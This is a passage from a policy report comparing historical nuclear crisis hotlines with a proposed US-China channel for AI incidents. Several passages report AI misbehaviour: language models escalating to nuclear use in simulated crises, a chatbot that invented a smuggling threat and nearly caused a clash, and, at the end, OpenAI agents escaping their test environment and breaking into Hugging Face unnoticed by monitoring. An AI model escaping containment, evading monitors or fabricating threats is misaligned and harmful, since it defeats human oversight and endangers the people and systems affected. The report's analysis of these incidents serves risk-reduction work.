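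By one count, 18 of the 21 messages were attempts to manage the crisis, one was a threat, and two were mixed or unclear. No later crisis has left such a full record, because neither government has published a list of the times it used the line. In October 1973 Leonid Brezhnev sent his most alarming message, about possible Soviet intervention in Egypt, through his embassy in Washington rather than over the line. In November 1983 some Soviet forces went on alert during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, but neither side is known to have sent a message. American leaders did not realise how worried Moscow was, and Soviet leaders who suspected an attack had little reason to ask the other side about it. The Soviet Union is also said to have used the line in December 1984 to explain that a missile flying towards West Germany, which came down in Finland, was a mistake. The evidence for that message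 is thin.

### Routine notices between duty officers

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the following year. Their duty officers pass on mostly routine notices about missiles, inspections and military exercises, and do not negotiate. Under New START alone, the two centres had exchanged more than 25,000 notices by early 2023.

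Russia's suspension of the treaty ended most of that traffic, but the centres continued to handle launch notices under the 1988 agreement. Russia's warning before it fired the Oreshnik missile at Dnipro in 2024 also reached Washington through the centres. The officers were already on duty and used to receiving Russian messages, so they did not need a new political decision to receive this one.

In 2013 the two governments also agreed to warn each other about serious cyber incidents through the centres. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this arrangement to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The message got through, on a subject the centres' founders had never considered, but it is not known whether it changed what Russia did.

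A line without a routine purpose has been used less. The American and Russian militaries set up a separate link on 1 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, to prevent accidental clashes. By that November, American officials said they had used it for only one real message.

### The Tuesday call

The armies of India and Pakistan have had a dedicated line since the aftermath of their 1971 war. It connects their directors general of military operations, who plan and run each army's operations. In New Delhi, a major or lieutenant colonel always sits by the phone (Singh, 2025), and lifting the receiver rings another phone 700 kilometres away at Pakistan's army headquarters in Rawalpindi. According to Open Magazine's *The All-Weather Hotline*, the two sides speak every Tuesday at ten in the morning, or the next day if Tuesday is a public holiday in either country.

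The Tuesday calls continued through the Kargil war of 1999. V. P. Malik, then India's army chief, wrote that the army had deliberately decided to continue them and had told the cabinet's security committee. *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Sethi 2024) draws on his account. The Pakistani officers at first pretended to know nothing about the intrusion, but they talked about defusing the situation once India began using air power. The calls gave India information about its enemy, so it had a selfish reason to keep the line open. They became more useful when Pakistan decided to withdraw, because the two armies had to coordinate the movement of troops who had just been fighting each other.

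The hotline has also helped restore calm along the Line of Control, where the two armies recommitted themselves to their 2003 ceasefire in 2013, 2018 and 2021. Scroll.in's *Indian and Pakistani armies agree to implement 2003 ceasefire* reported that in 2018 the armies' operations chiefs promised over the hotline to observe the 2003 understanding "in letter and spirit". That promise soon failed, while the 2021 one lasted more than four years. The officers could agree terms quickly when their governments wanted calm, but they could not keep their governments committed to it. In 2013, for example, the operations chiefs met because their prime ministers had told them to.

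Mistrust also limits the line's usefulness. *Crisis Prevention and Management in South Asia* (Cervasio, Wheeler and McClafferty, 2024) found that each side has worried that the other might use the line to deceive, and that neither has been as open in crises as it could have been.

Political leaders have made less use of direct lines. Sethi says the two prime ministers have had one since 1989 and that India's Atal Bihari Vajpayee used it early in the Kargil war. Cervasio and colleagues say the leaders have no formal line, which suggests that the 1989 line has mattered little since then. On 27 February 2019, when both countries were reportedly threatening missile strikes, Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, asked through his high commissioner to speak to Narendra Modi. Modi's office replied that he "was not available at this hour" and that Khan could pass on any urgent message through India's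 high commissioner. India's national security adviser and the head of Pakistan's main intelligence service reportedly talked through a private back channel during the crisis.

### The call of 10 May 2025

The military line between India and Pakistan failed at the start of the May 2025 fighting, though the phones were working. After India's first strikes on 7 May, its operations chief, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, tried to explain them to his Pakistani counterpart. He said Pakistan "brusquely turned down" the approach and told him a severe response was coming, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Did Attempt To Communicate In Immediate Wake Of Operation Sindoor'*. In The Express Tribune's *Pakistan never requested ceasefire* (2025), Pakistan's military spokesman said instead that India had asked for a ceasefire that night, and that Pakistan had said it would reply only after retaliating.

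The two accounts differ on what India wanted, but in both, India made contact and Pakistan was not ready to talk. A government that has just been attacked may see an early conversation as an attempt to stop it from retaliating.

Both sides were ready to talk three days later, on 10 May. India struck Pakistani air bases early that day. Ghai said that a message came over the line that morning asking whether he was willing to talk (NDTV, *'Received A Message From Pak'*). India's foreign ministry said that it received the request for a call through Pakistan's high commission at 12:37 (The Federal, *'Indus treaty in abeyance until…'*), and that Pakistan had technical trouble connecting to the line at first. The officers spoke at 15:35 and agreed on a ceasefire from 17:00.

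The three-hour delay between the request and the call may have been deliberate. India's former defence chief, Anil Chauhan, said in August 2026 that India had kept Pakistan waiting, according to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026). India wanted to achieve its military objectives before it considered a ceasefire, and had already planned more strikes. A government that thinks it is winning may delay its answer even when the crisis line works.

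The call itself also did not persuade either side to stop. India's foreign ministry credited "force of Indian arms", according to The Week's *India pushes back against Trump's claims on Kashmir* (2025). Chauhan thought Pakistan sought a ceasefire because it believed its own strikes had succeeded, while Pakistan's spokesman mentioned requests from foreign mediators. Washington said it had brokered the deal. According to OPB (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he and Vice President JD Vance had been in touch with top officials of both countries for two days. The Consulate General of India, San Francisco, confirms at least that Vance called Modi on 9 May to warn him of a possible major Pakistani attack.

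All these explanations could be partly true. The crisis line gave the two governments a way to carry out a decision they had reached for other reasons. They still needed an officer on each side with the authority to stop the firing, and an agreed hour and wording. American diplomats could have relayed those details, but probably more slowly and with more room for error.

Within hours, India and Pakistan accused each other of breaking the ceasefire, and on 11 May India warned Pakistan over the hotline that it would respond to any further violations, according to The Financial Express' *Indian military warns Pakistan against ceasefire violations*. Open Magazine says the violations then stopped. The two officers talked again on 12 May and agreed to consider reducing troops along the border.

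In August 2026 India's foreign minister told parliament that India and Pakistan were still holding talks between their military operations chiefs, giving notice of missile tests and exchanging nuclear lists (The Daily Observer, *India-Pakistan maintain functional ties through DGMO talks*, 2026). According to Yousaf's *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue* (2026), serving officials from both countries had also joined unofficial talks on crisis communication that June.

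### The BrahMos launch

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and came down near Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. The flight lasted only a few minutes, so a warning from India might not have arrived before the missile landed. But Pakistani commanders spent the following hours trying to work out whether it was an accident, a test of their defences or the start of an attack. Pakistan reportedly began preparing to retaliate.

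India did not publicly admit the accident until 11 March, a day after Pakistan's military had revealed it. Sethi reports that neither side is publicly known to have used a crisis line. The next routine call between the armies was six days away. Sethi thinks either government should have made contact as a matter of common sense, India to explain or Pakistan to ask.

India and Pakistan had the equipment, practice and precedent to use their line. In October 2011, when an Indian army helicopter strayed into Pakistan in bad weather, their operations chiefs used the line to deal with it. That case was easier in at least one way, because Pakistan was holding the helicopter and its crew and India needed to talk to get them back. India had no such reason to call in 2022, and it had a serious failure to admit.

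No rule clearly required an Indian duty officer to warn of an unarmed cruise missile, since the agreements of 2005 and 2007 cover only ballistic missile tests and nuclear weapons accidents. India has not explained its silence, so it is impossible to tell whether officials decided not to call, waited for someone senior to decide, or were still finding out what had happened.

Indian officials may well have been unsure what caused the launch. India's first public statement blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Five months later, the air force dismissed three officers after an inquiry found that they had not followed procedure. If India had given a prompt and honest warning, it might therefore have named the wrong cause, but Pakistan would still have learned what it most needed to know, that India had not meant to fire and was not about to fire again.

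This is the closest real case to the situation the AI incident channel is meant for, and on the public evidence the existing channels failed. This did not lead to war, partly because the missile was unarmed, it landed harmlessly, and relations were fairly calm. Pakistan would have found it much harder to wait for an explanation in May 2025.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in April 1998 to set up a line between their governments and activated it during President Bill Clinton's visit that June, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. They added a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. A call on the defence link needs notice, by most accounts about 48 hours, so it is closer to a secure line for scheduled calls than to an emergency line.

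The United States and China had also signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998, under which their officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. These meetings resemble the yearly reviews under the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, but the officers have no detailed rules of conduct to review, and the agreement provides no way to talk during an incident.

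In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. Washington said it had hit the building by mistake. Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take his call until about a week after the bombing. By then crowds had attacked American diplomatic buildings in China.

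On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China detained its crew of 24. American officials tried for hours to reach someone in authority. The deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, later said that "it is sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone." Diplomats settled the matter through the American embassy, and the crew went home after 11 days. Officers did not discuss the collision under the maritime agreement until that September.

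The regular talks have been easy to cancel. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China punished the United States by calling off a planned conversation between regional commanders, a meeting on defence policy and the next maritime safety talks. This use of linkage removed three ways of managing an accident while China's own exercises around Taiwan were making one more likely.

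In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. The US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China refused. Its defense ministry said the shooting had not created a suitable atmosphere for a conversation. Kurt Campbell, then the White House official responsible for Asia, had already complained that earlier hotlines had "just rung, kind of endlessly in empty rooms".

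But China sometimes answers. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a surprise attack by the United States. Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that no attack was coming. He called again in January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol. Li took both calls. Milley was offering the reassurance that China wanted, whereas Austin called just after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon.

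### Why China declines calls

Part of the explanation is bureaucratic. Mishra (2024), in *China*, interviewed Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who used to work in Beijing. Zhao said that a telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound, reportedly receives messages on the defence lines first and then decides which military body should get them. In such a system, an officer who knows about a collision may have no authority to discuss it, and the leaders who do may want to settle on a position before anyone speaks.

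Zhao also cited "divergent views" about "what constitutes risky military behavior" as a major reason for China's reluctance to accept crisis measures. American officers tend to regard a surveillance flight near China as lawful and routine and to see the risk in a Chinese pilot flying too close to it, while Chinese officers tend to regard the flight itself as the risk. At a security conference in Singapore in June 2023, China's then defence minister, Li Shangfu, said the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away from waters and airspace near China, and advised other countries to "mind your own business".

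That reasoning makes it easy to see a crisis line as a favour to the United States. American accounts of talks with Chinese officials often include a comparison with seat belts, which may encourage a driver who is already speeding to go faster. On this view, American commanders are more willing to patrol close to China if they expect a phone call to contain any accident, and doubt about whether Beijing will answer should make them more careful.

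The argument is coherent and rests on what economists call moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when protected from the consequences. There is little sign, however, that silence has worked. American surveillance flights near China resumed about five weeks after the Hainan collision, and American patrols continued through the months of silence in 2022 and 2023. Silence is also dangerous for China, because its leaders cannot know whether an American commander who cannot get an explanation will assume the worst.

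Other behaviour suggests that Beijing objects less to communication than to unscheduled contact on American terms. Zhao said that China usually prefers private, direct, bilateral exchanges when it is genuinely worried about escalation. He described a separate line that lets the Americans warn their Chinese counterparts of imminent satellite collisions without going through the foreign ministry. These warnings involve no accusation and help the recipient protect its own equipment. Beijing also opened a line with Taiwan in 2015, but suspended it the next year after a president less favourable to unification took office there.

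The military channels with Washington reopened after Presidents Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023. Senior officers spoke that December, the maritime safety talks resumed in April 2024, and regional commanders held their first call that September. Reopening the channels took a summit and more than a year, which is far too slow for a crisis.

The military memorandum that China and the United States promised in September 2026 is meant to cover crisis prevention as well as communication, but the Chinese statement gave few details, according to ABC News. A memorandum that only promised more meetings would leave the main weakness in place, because the two countries could already hold scheduled talks but had trouble communicating during unexpected incidents.

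### Whether the calls changed anything

Historians can show that governments used a crisis line much more easily than they can show that the line changed what happened. Governments have reasons to publish the messages that make them look wise. Better relations may also lead to both a new line and a peaceful end to the next crisis, even if the line had no effect. Historians can rarely find a similar crisis in which the same two countries had no line for comparison.

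The evidence that crisis lines help is strongest for carrying out decisions that both governments had already made. Records show that the operations chiefs of the Indian and Pakistani armies arranged the details of a withdrawal in 1999 and a time to stop firing in 2025. Without the line, the fighting would probably still have ended, but perhaps some hours later, with more deaths and more chances to escalate.

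Some evidence suggests that crisis lines help a government explain its own movements. The best example is Johnson's message about the Liberty, which Kosygin evidently took seriously enough to pass on, but nobody has shown that Soviet or Egyptian commanders would otherwise have mistaken the American planes for an attack. The evidence is weakest for the most ambitious claim, that a message can persuade a leader to give up a course of action. Kosygin's threat and Johnson's reply came as Israel was finishing its campaign anyway. Milley believed that his calls reduced Chinese fears, but China has published nothing that would confirm it.

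Leaders today also have other ways to talk, including ordinary phones and encrypted apps, so a dedicated line saves less time than it did in 1963. It may still help prove who is calling. After the Mumbai attack of 2008, a hoax caller posing as a senior Indian leader got through to Pakistan's leadership, and Sethi says the situation could have got out of hand. Verifying callers could matter more as AI makes voices easier to fake. But most existing lines end in capital cities and may not survive a major war, when leaders would have the fewest other ways to talk.

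Routine contact seems to keep a line working, but it cannot make a government use the line. The Indian and Pakistani armies spoke every week in 2022, yet as far as is known neither called the other about the BrahMos missile. The successful calls differed from the others mostly in what each side stood to gain. India wanted its helicopter crew back in 2011, and Chinese commanders wanted to hear in 2020 that no attack was coming. After the BrahMos launch, India had only an embarrassing admission to make, and after the balloon, China expected to gain little from talking to Austin.

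## Whether the lessons carry over to AI

AI differs enough from reactors, warships and missiles that some researchers doubt whether the old agreements are any guide to it. Those are large objects that rivals can usually see, and governments own most of them. Rivals can hardly observe AI, private companies own much of it, it may work faster than leaders can telephone each other, and its faults can look like attacks. A country might also gain more from a lasting lead in AI than from keeping an agreement, and Washington and Beijing have not settled what counts as a serious AI incident.

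All six differences are real, but most of them weaken the case for AI arms limits much more than the case for an incident channel.

### What a rival can see

India can disclose the latitude and longitude of a reactor, and the reactor will still be there next year. The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. These are stored in a file, which someone could copy to another country without leaving anything for a satellite to photograph. The use of a model is no easier to see, since the same software can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army.

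Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain the difference in terms of measurement. INF Treaty inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted lookalike by measuring neutrons. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers can partly trace how a model reaches its answers, but not well enough to give proof that experts everywhere would accept.

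In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and both run through the whole economy. An inspector who examined a leading AI model closely enough to rule out military use might learn a good deal about the host country's army and the company that built it, whereas an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft.

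Large data centres are a partial exception, as Daley points out, because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But one data centre may serve shoppers, scientists and intelligence agencies at the same time. Even summary records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store those records and analyse them later with better AI. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the most monitoring a state can safely accept may therefore fall as analysis improves.

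These problems are serious for any agreement that needs inspectors, but several agreements have lasted without them. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear facilities even though neither can prove that the other's list is complete. A promise not to bomb data centres could also work without inspectors, since a bombed building is easy to see. An incident channel is harder to check because a government may never find out that it should have received a warning. The nuclear accident agreements of 1971 and 2007 have the same weakness.

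### Speed, and what May 2025 showed

In *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, the analyst Sahar Khan warns that Indian or Pakistani commanders might have only seconds to verify a threat and might trust a machine's output too readily, a tendency called automation bias. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

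The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 are the obvious test, because both countries have nuclear weapons and had been adding AI to their forces. *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan* (Mirza and Mujahid, 2025) reports that India had already put 140 AI-based surveillance systems along its borders with Pakistan and China, and that Pakistan's air force had opened an AI centre in 2020.

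The most specific account of AI in the fighting comes from Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian army's information systems at the time. He said the army used about 23 applications to build a common picture of operations, intelligence and supplies. AI combined data from many sensors, and small language models helped analyse it, according to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025). ThePrint reported that he also said the army had fed AI 26 years of data on Pakistani military movements and achieved 94 percent accuracy. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* describes live feeds arriving on a single screen "for the commander to take action", which suggests that officers still made the decisions.

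Other descriptions are more dramatic. According to an article in South Asian Voices, the two countries used AI targeting to strike major cities and military installations. The article also reports an Indian claim to have stopped incoming drones with Akashteer, an air defence system it calls fully autonomous.

| Statement about May 2025 | Basis | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides attacked with drones | Both countries' accounts, outside researchers, and wreckage that India recovered | Documented, but a drone need not use AI |
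| India used AI to combine and analyse battlefield data | A senior officer responsible for the systems | Probably true, though it is India's own account |
| The AI was 94 percent accurate | The same officer | A claim by one side about its own success |
| Akashteer stopped drones without human decisions | Indian claims, repeated by commentators | Not established |
| AI left leaders less time to decide | Analysts' reasoning | Not shown |

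India's Press Information Bureau lists Turkish-made drones, quadcopters and commercial drones among the recovered wreckage. It also says the Indian air force jammed Pakistan's air defences and finished its mission in 23 minutes. That figure covers only the attack itself, so it doesn't show how long anyone had to decide on it.

South Asian Voices argues that AI-enabled systems almost entirely bypass the usual stages of a crisis, in which officials detect an event, verify it and deliberate. It gives no example from the fighting, and the known timetable suggests otherwise, since leaders had hours and days to decide. India struck 15 days after the Pahalgam attack, and both governments later delayed talking on the military hotline until it suited them.

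This evidence covers only political decisions. An air defence crew facing a group of drones may well have had only seconds to decide, and AI may have shortened or lengthened that time. Neither government has published the timings needed to tell.

Even without AI, a weapon can strike before a telephone warning arrives, as the BrahMos missile accident of 2022 showed. But a message that arrives after the event can still influence the response. Suppose a government needs one hour to notice an AI fault and two to approve a warning, and the recipient needs another hour to check it. The warning helps if the recipient's leaders take twelve hours to decide on retaliation, but no channel can help if a machine retaliates within a minute.

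Speed therefore undermines the precedents mainly where armed forces automate their response. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments in which five language models, playing national leaders in simulated crises, all tended to escalate and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but later experiments with 12 newer models gave similar results. Simulations are poor evidence of what a government would do, but these results are a good reason to leave the decision to retaliate to people. An incident channel may work only if both sides also keep a promise to do this.

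### Companies that find out first

The Soviet navy knew when one of its own ships had hit an American one. With AI, a company's engineers may be the first to notice that a model has done something dangerous. They may have to convince their managers and lawyers before anyone tells the government, which takes time. The company also has reasons to wait, since an admission could bring lawsuits or help a competitor. If the company has released a model's weights for anyone to download, it may never learn what the model did.

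According to EconoTimes, the public account of the model that got into an Australian government service in June 2026 came from its developer, OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed the incident even though it was embarrassing, which suggests that incidents can sometimes become public under private ownership. State ownership did not lead to a prompt warning after the BrahMos launch.

A government can also change what companies must report. Daley's proposal for monitoring AI training relies on national laws that would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. Requiring companies to report serious faults within hours would demand less of them. Private ownership makes the channel slower and less complete, but each government could fix much of that problem itself.

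### Faults that look like attacks, and faults nobody notices

When two warships collide, both crews know which ships were involved, even if they disagree about who was at fault. An AI system that breaks into a foreign network by mistake may leave the same traces as a hostile intelligence service. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that a large air raid would be obvious, but a state could keep a cyberattack or sabotage secret. Khan sees a similar problem with drones, because their launch sites may be hidden or disputed and other groups can fly them too.

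This uncertainty makes a warning more valuable but harder to believe, because a real attacker could send the same message to gain time. A warning would be easier to believe if it helped the victim find and stop the intrusion, since an attacker would have little reason to give that help.

A government also cannot warn anyone about a fault it has not noticed. CNN reported in September 2026 that an AI chatbot had nearly caused a clash between the United States and China that spring, during the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific had asked the chatbot about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and it invented a nuclear smuggling threat, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* says American forces nearly moved to intercept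 the ship. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treats the episode as proof that people worry about the wrong AI dangers. The coverage rests largely on CNN's sources, who were connected to the US military and whom outsiders cannot question, so it amounts to a single report.

If the report is right, a duty to send alerts would not have helped while the Americans believed the chatbot, because they thought they had found a smuggler. They could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but a suspicious officer would hardly expect an honest answer. The American-Soviet agreement of 1971 is a better precedent than the naval rules because it also covered unexplained incidents and alarming signs on warning systems. Under an AI agreement modelled on it, a government would report something it did not understand without first having to establish that its own system was at fault.

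### What a lasting lead would be worth

Breaking an AI agreement may win a country a permanent advantage, which hiding a nuclear accident could not. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A government that believes this has a strong reason to cheat on any limit. In the repeated game, a permanent lead would raise the gain from a breach and leave the other side less able to retaliate later.

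The value of such a lead is disputed, even within the collection by Kreps and colleagues. James Fearon argues there that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker could not test its plan in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnected networks and other ways of delivering its weapons. If Fearon is right, the loser of the race could still destroy the winner, which limits the value of winning. Vaynman and Volpe assume, without trying to prove it, that leads will be short and uncertain. Neither view is fully reassuring because, as Mueller's chapter explains, leaders act on what they believe about AI. A country that wrongly expected to lose everything might still attack first.

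The high stakes are a much stronger argument against a cap on AI development than against an incident channel. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan less than two weeks after the report of his warning, and left chip export controls out of it. He evidently saw no conflict between racing China and exchanging warnings with it. An account of how a model escaped control may still reveal what the model can do, which is a reason to leave technical details out of a warning but would rarely be a good reason to say nothing.

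### What counts as an incident

The launch notice agreement of 1988 depends on an event that both sides can recognise. The AI incident channel has no such event, and the two governments' different names for the channel make it even less clear what it covers. A chatbot's misreading of a cargo list could have had worse consequences than many faults in more advanced systems, even though the chatbot is hardly "super intelligence". Technical definitions also go out of date. Daley notes that a limit based on the computing power used in training would miss models that became more capable through more efficient methods or by doing more computation when answering a question.

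Earlier agreements worked without exact definitions when officials had a regular way to interpret them. At the yearly naval reviews, officials worked out what "well clear" meant. The 1973 promise to consult about nuclear danger was equally vague, but it had no such routine and did little in that October's crisis. A vague AI agreement could therefore improve with practice, as long as officials discuss some cases before its first crisis.

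### What does carry over

Neither Washington nor Beijing would gain from a war that began with a software fault. That shared interest is much like the one that led two navies to write rules for their captains, and it does not depend on either government being able to inspect an AI model. It may be stronger with AI, because each side knows less about how its own systems will behave.

A state also gives up little military advantage by sending a warning. It keeps all its weapons, and a short message about what happened and where would reveal much less than an inspection. China already accepts American warnings about satellite collisions, and the American and Russian risk reduction centres have carried a cyber warning as well as missile notices.

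Sending a warning is more embarrassing than a routine exchange, so India's silence after the BrahMos launch is a better guide to how governments would handle one than any of the routine exchanges. Governments give up little militarily by having an incident channel, so they are likely to keep it open, but only somewhat likely to use it when it matters.

### Which precedent each AI agreement resembles

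Three questions help to classify an AI agreement. Would keeping it mean giving up something useful in a war? Could the other side detect a breach without special access? Would checking compliance reveal secrets? The table applies these questions to the American and Chinese commitments and to several agreements that governments might make later.

| AI agreement | Closer to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
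| Alerts about AI incidents | Non-attack and naval agreements | Neither side gives up a capability, and an alert reveals little |
| Rules for encounters between drones or uncrewed ships | Non-attack and naval agreements | Each side can observe the other's conduct and complain about it |
| No attacks on listed AI data centres | Non-attack and naval agreements, with a greater temptation to cheat | Bombing would be obvious, but sabotage might not be |
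| Human control over nuclear use (Lima, 2024) | Non-attack and naval agreements, with less visible compliance | Both sides probably want it anyway |
| Human involvement in major military operations (Shenzhen, 2026) | Arms limits with inspection | It may cost speed in a war, and outsiders cannot see who decided |
| Advance declaration of large training runs | Arms limits with inspection | It limits nothing, but monitors must check records that reveal a country's progress |
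| A cap on training, or a ban on a type of military AI | Arms limits with inspection | It removes a possible advantage and needs close checking |

The promise not to attack data centres is less secure than the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan on which it is modelled. Bombing a reactor could spread radiation across the border, which gives the attacker a reason to hold back even without an agreement, but bombing a data centre has no such effect. Mueller's chapter is about countries that might attack a rival's AI facilities because they fear losing the race, so strategists already take this temptation seriously.

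The Lima and Shenzhen commitments sound alike but belong in different groups. Khan observes that neither India nor Pakistan has signalled support for letting machines decide on nuclear use, although the two have made no joint promise about it. A rule that rivals follow without an agreement is probably easy for them to keep. The two countries disagree more about autonomy in conventional weapons. Pakistan wants binding limits, while India resists outright bans and was one of four countries to vote against a 2023 United Nations resolution that raised concerns about such weapons, according to Mirza and Mujahid. The Shenzhen understanding could move towards the first group if it covered only decisions to start a war, where taking a few minutes for human thought would do little harm. If it also covered how forces fight once a war has begun, commanders would have much more reason to break it.

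Vaynman and Volpe suggest a way to make some arms limits easier to check. Leading states and companies would form what they call an "AI cartel" and agree to give military AI distinct hardware or other recognisable markers, which would distinguish it from civilian AI. The markers would have to be hard to remove, since a government preparing for war would have good reason to try.

Daley also uses the word "warning", but for declaring training runs in advance. A rival would learn from such declarations how fast a country was progressing, so they are more like New START's data exchanges. An incident alert would be closer to the launch notices that Washington and Moscow kept sending after those exchanges stopped.

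## How an AI incident channel could be built to keep working

The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 still needs a standard form, a known office to receive it and a deadline for sending it. Duty officers already work with all three before American and Russian missile tests. Researchers have proposed several designs for the channel, which differ mainly over who should run it and how much else to build around it.

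### The proposals

Ruhl (2024) made an early case for an AI incident channel in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published on the legal website Lawfare weeks after the Geneva talks. He would accept either a dedicated AI hotline or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines. His model for such an agreement is the American-Soviet accidents agreement of 1971, which specified what both governments should report over a hotline they already had. He suggests that an AI agreement could also require notice of major training runs and new military AI systems.

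The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has published two designs. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, proposed a voluntary notification channel between civilian agencies. It would carry technical facts about dangers both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control and the theft of models by non-state groups, but would not handle clearly hostile acts by either state. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing forum modeled on the US-China maritime safety talks. The forum would agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards.

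*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking. Christopher LaRoche also draws on Cold War crisis contacts in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, though his main concern is the lack of shared criteria. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

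Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the next phase of talks cannot deliver a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns against drifting into enforceable limits on American AI companies. An incident channel can work without agreed red lines or such limits.

### Who runs the line

Elmgren and Koh would have the State Department run the American end of the channel, as it already does for the nuclear risk reduction link with Moscow. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main contact with AI developers, would supply the technical knowledge. China's Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI models and has good access to senior leaders.

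The argument for civilian hosts is that political quarrels are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. China's cancellation of military talks in 2022 and its refusal of the American defence secretary's call after the balloon incident support this argument. But political leaders also left calls unanswered in 1999 and 2001, and in a crisis, the officers preparing to retaliate need the warning most. The Indian and Pakistani armies arranged their 2025 ceasefire quickly because the two men talking could order their own forces to stop.

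The second IAPS proposal, by Godek and Elmgren, gives the military a larger role. It would have both civilian and military subgroups, and would adapt existing defence channels to deal with military AI in the physical world. The two proposals, both co-written by Elmgren, are compatible for simple cases. Two navies can discuss a stray drone, and civilian engineers can discuss a chatbot that leaks data. But an escaped AI agent in a port's computers during a standoff concerns both the military and the civilian engineers, and neither should have to wait for the other to pass on the message.

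The channel would probably work best with a civilian host and a military officer on every shift. The American risk reduction centre is similar, with a State Department director and a serving officer as deputy. China would find this harder to arrange. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. The leadership would therefore have to give the duty officers authority to communicate in advance of a crisis.

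Both ends of the channel also need engineers, because an operator who cannot read a server log could do little in an AI incident. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, endorsement by leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Expertise will not protect the channel from politicians, though, just as it did not protect the Indus Waters Treaty, which engineers ran.

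### A new line or an existing one

An existing line is worth using because people already staff it. This allowed the American and Russian risk reduction centres to carry a cyber warning in 2016, whereas the two militaries hardly used the separate link they set up in 2022.

Washington and Beijing have no equivalent of those centres that they could use. Their defence telephone link is too slow, and Elmgren and Koh point out that no existing line has staff with AI expertise or procedures for an AI incident. A new line is therefore the better choice here, but only if its staff have regular work to do. The old lines could serve as a backup, and leaders could use them to talk if the engineers' exchange goes badly.

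### What the Hugging Face break-in tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

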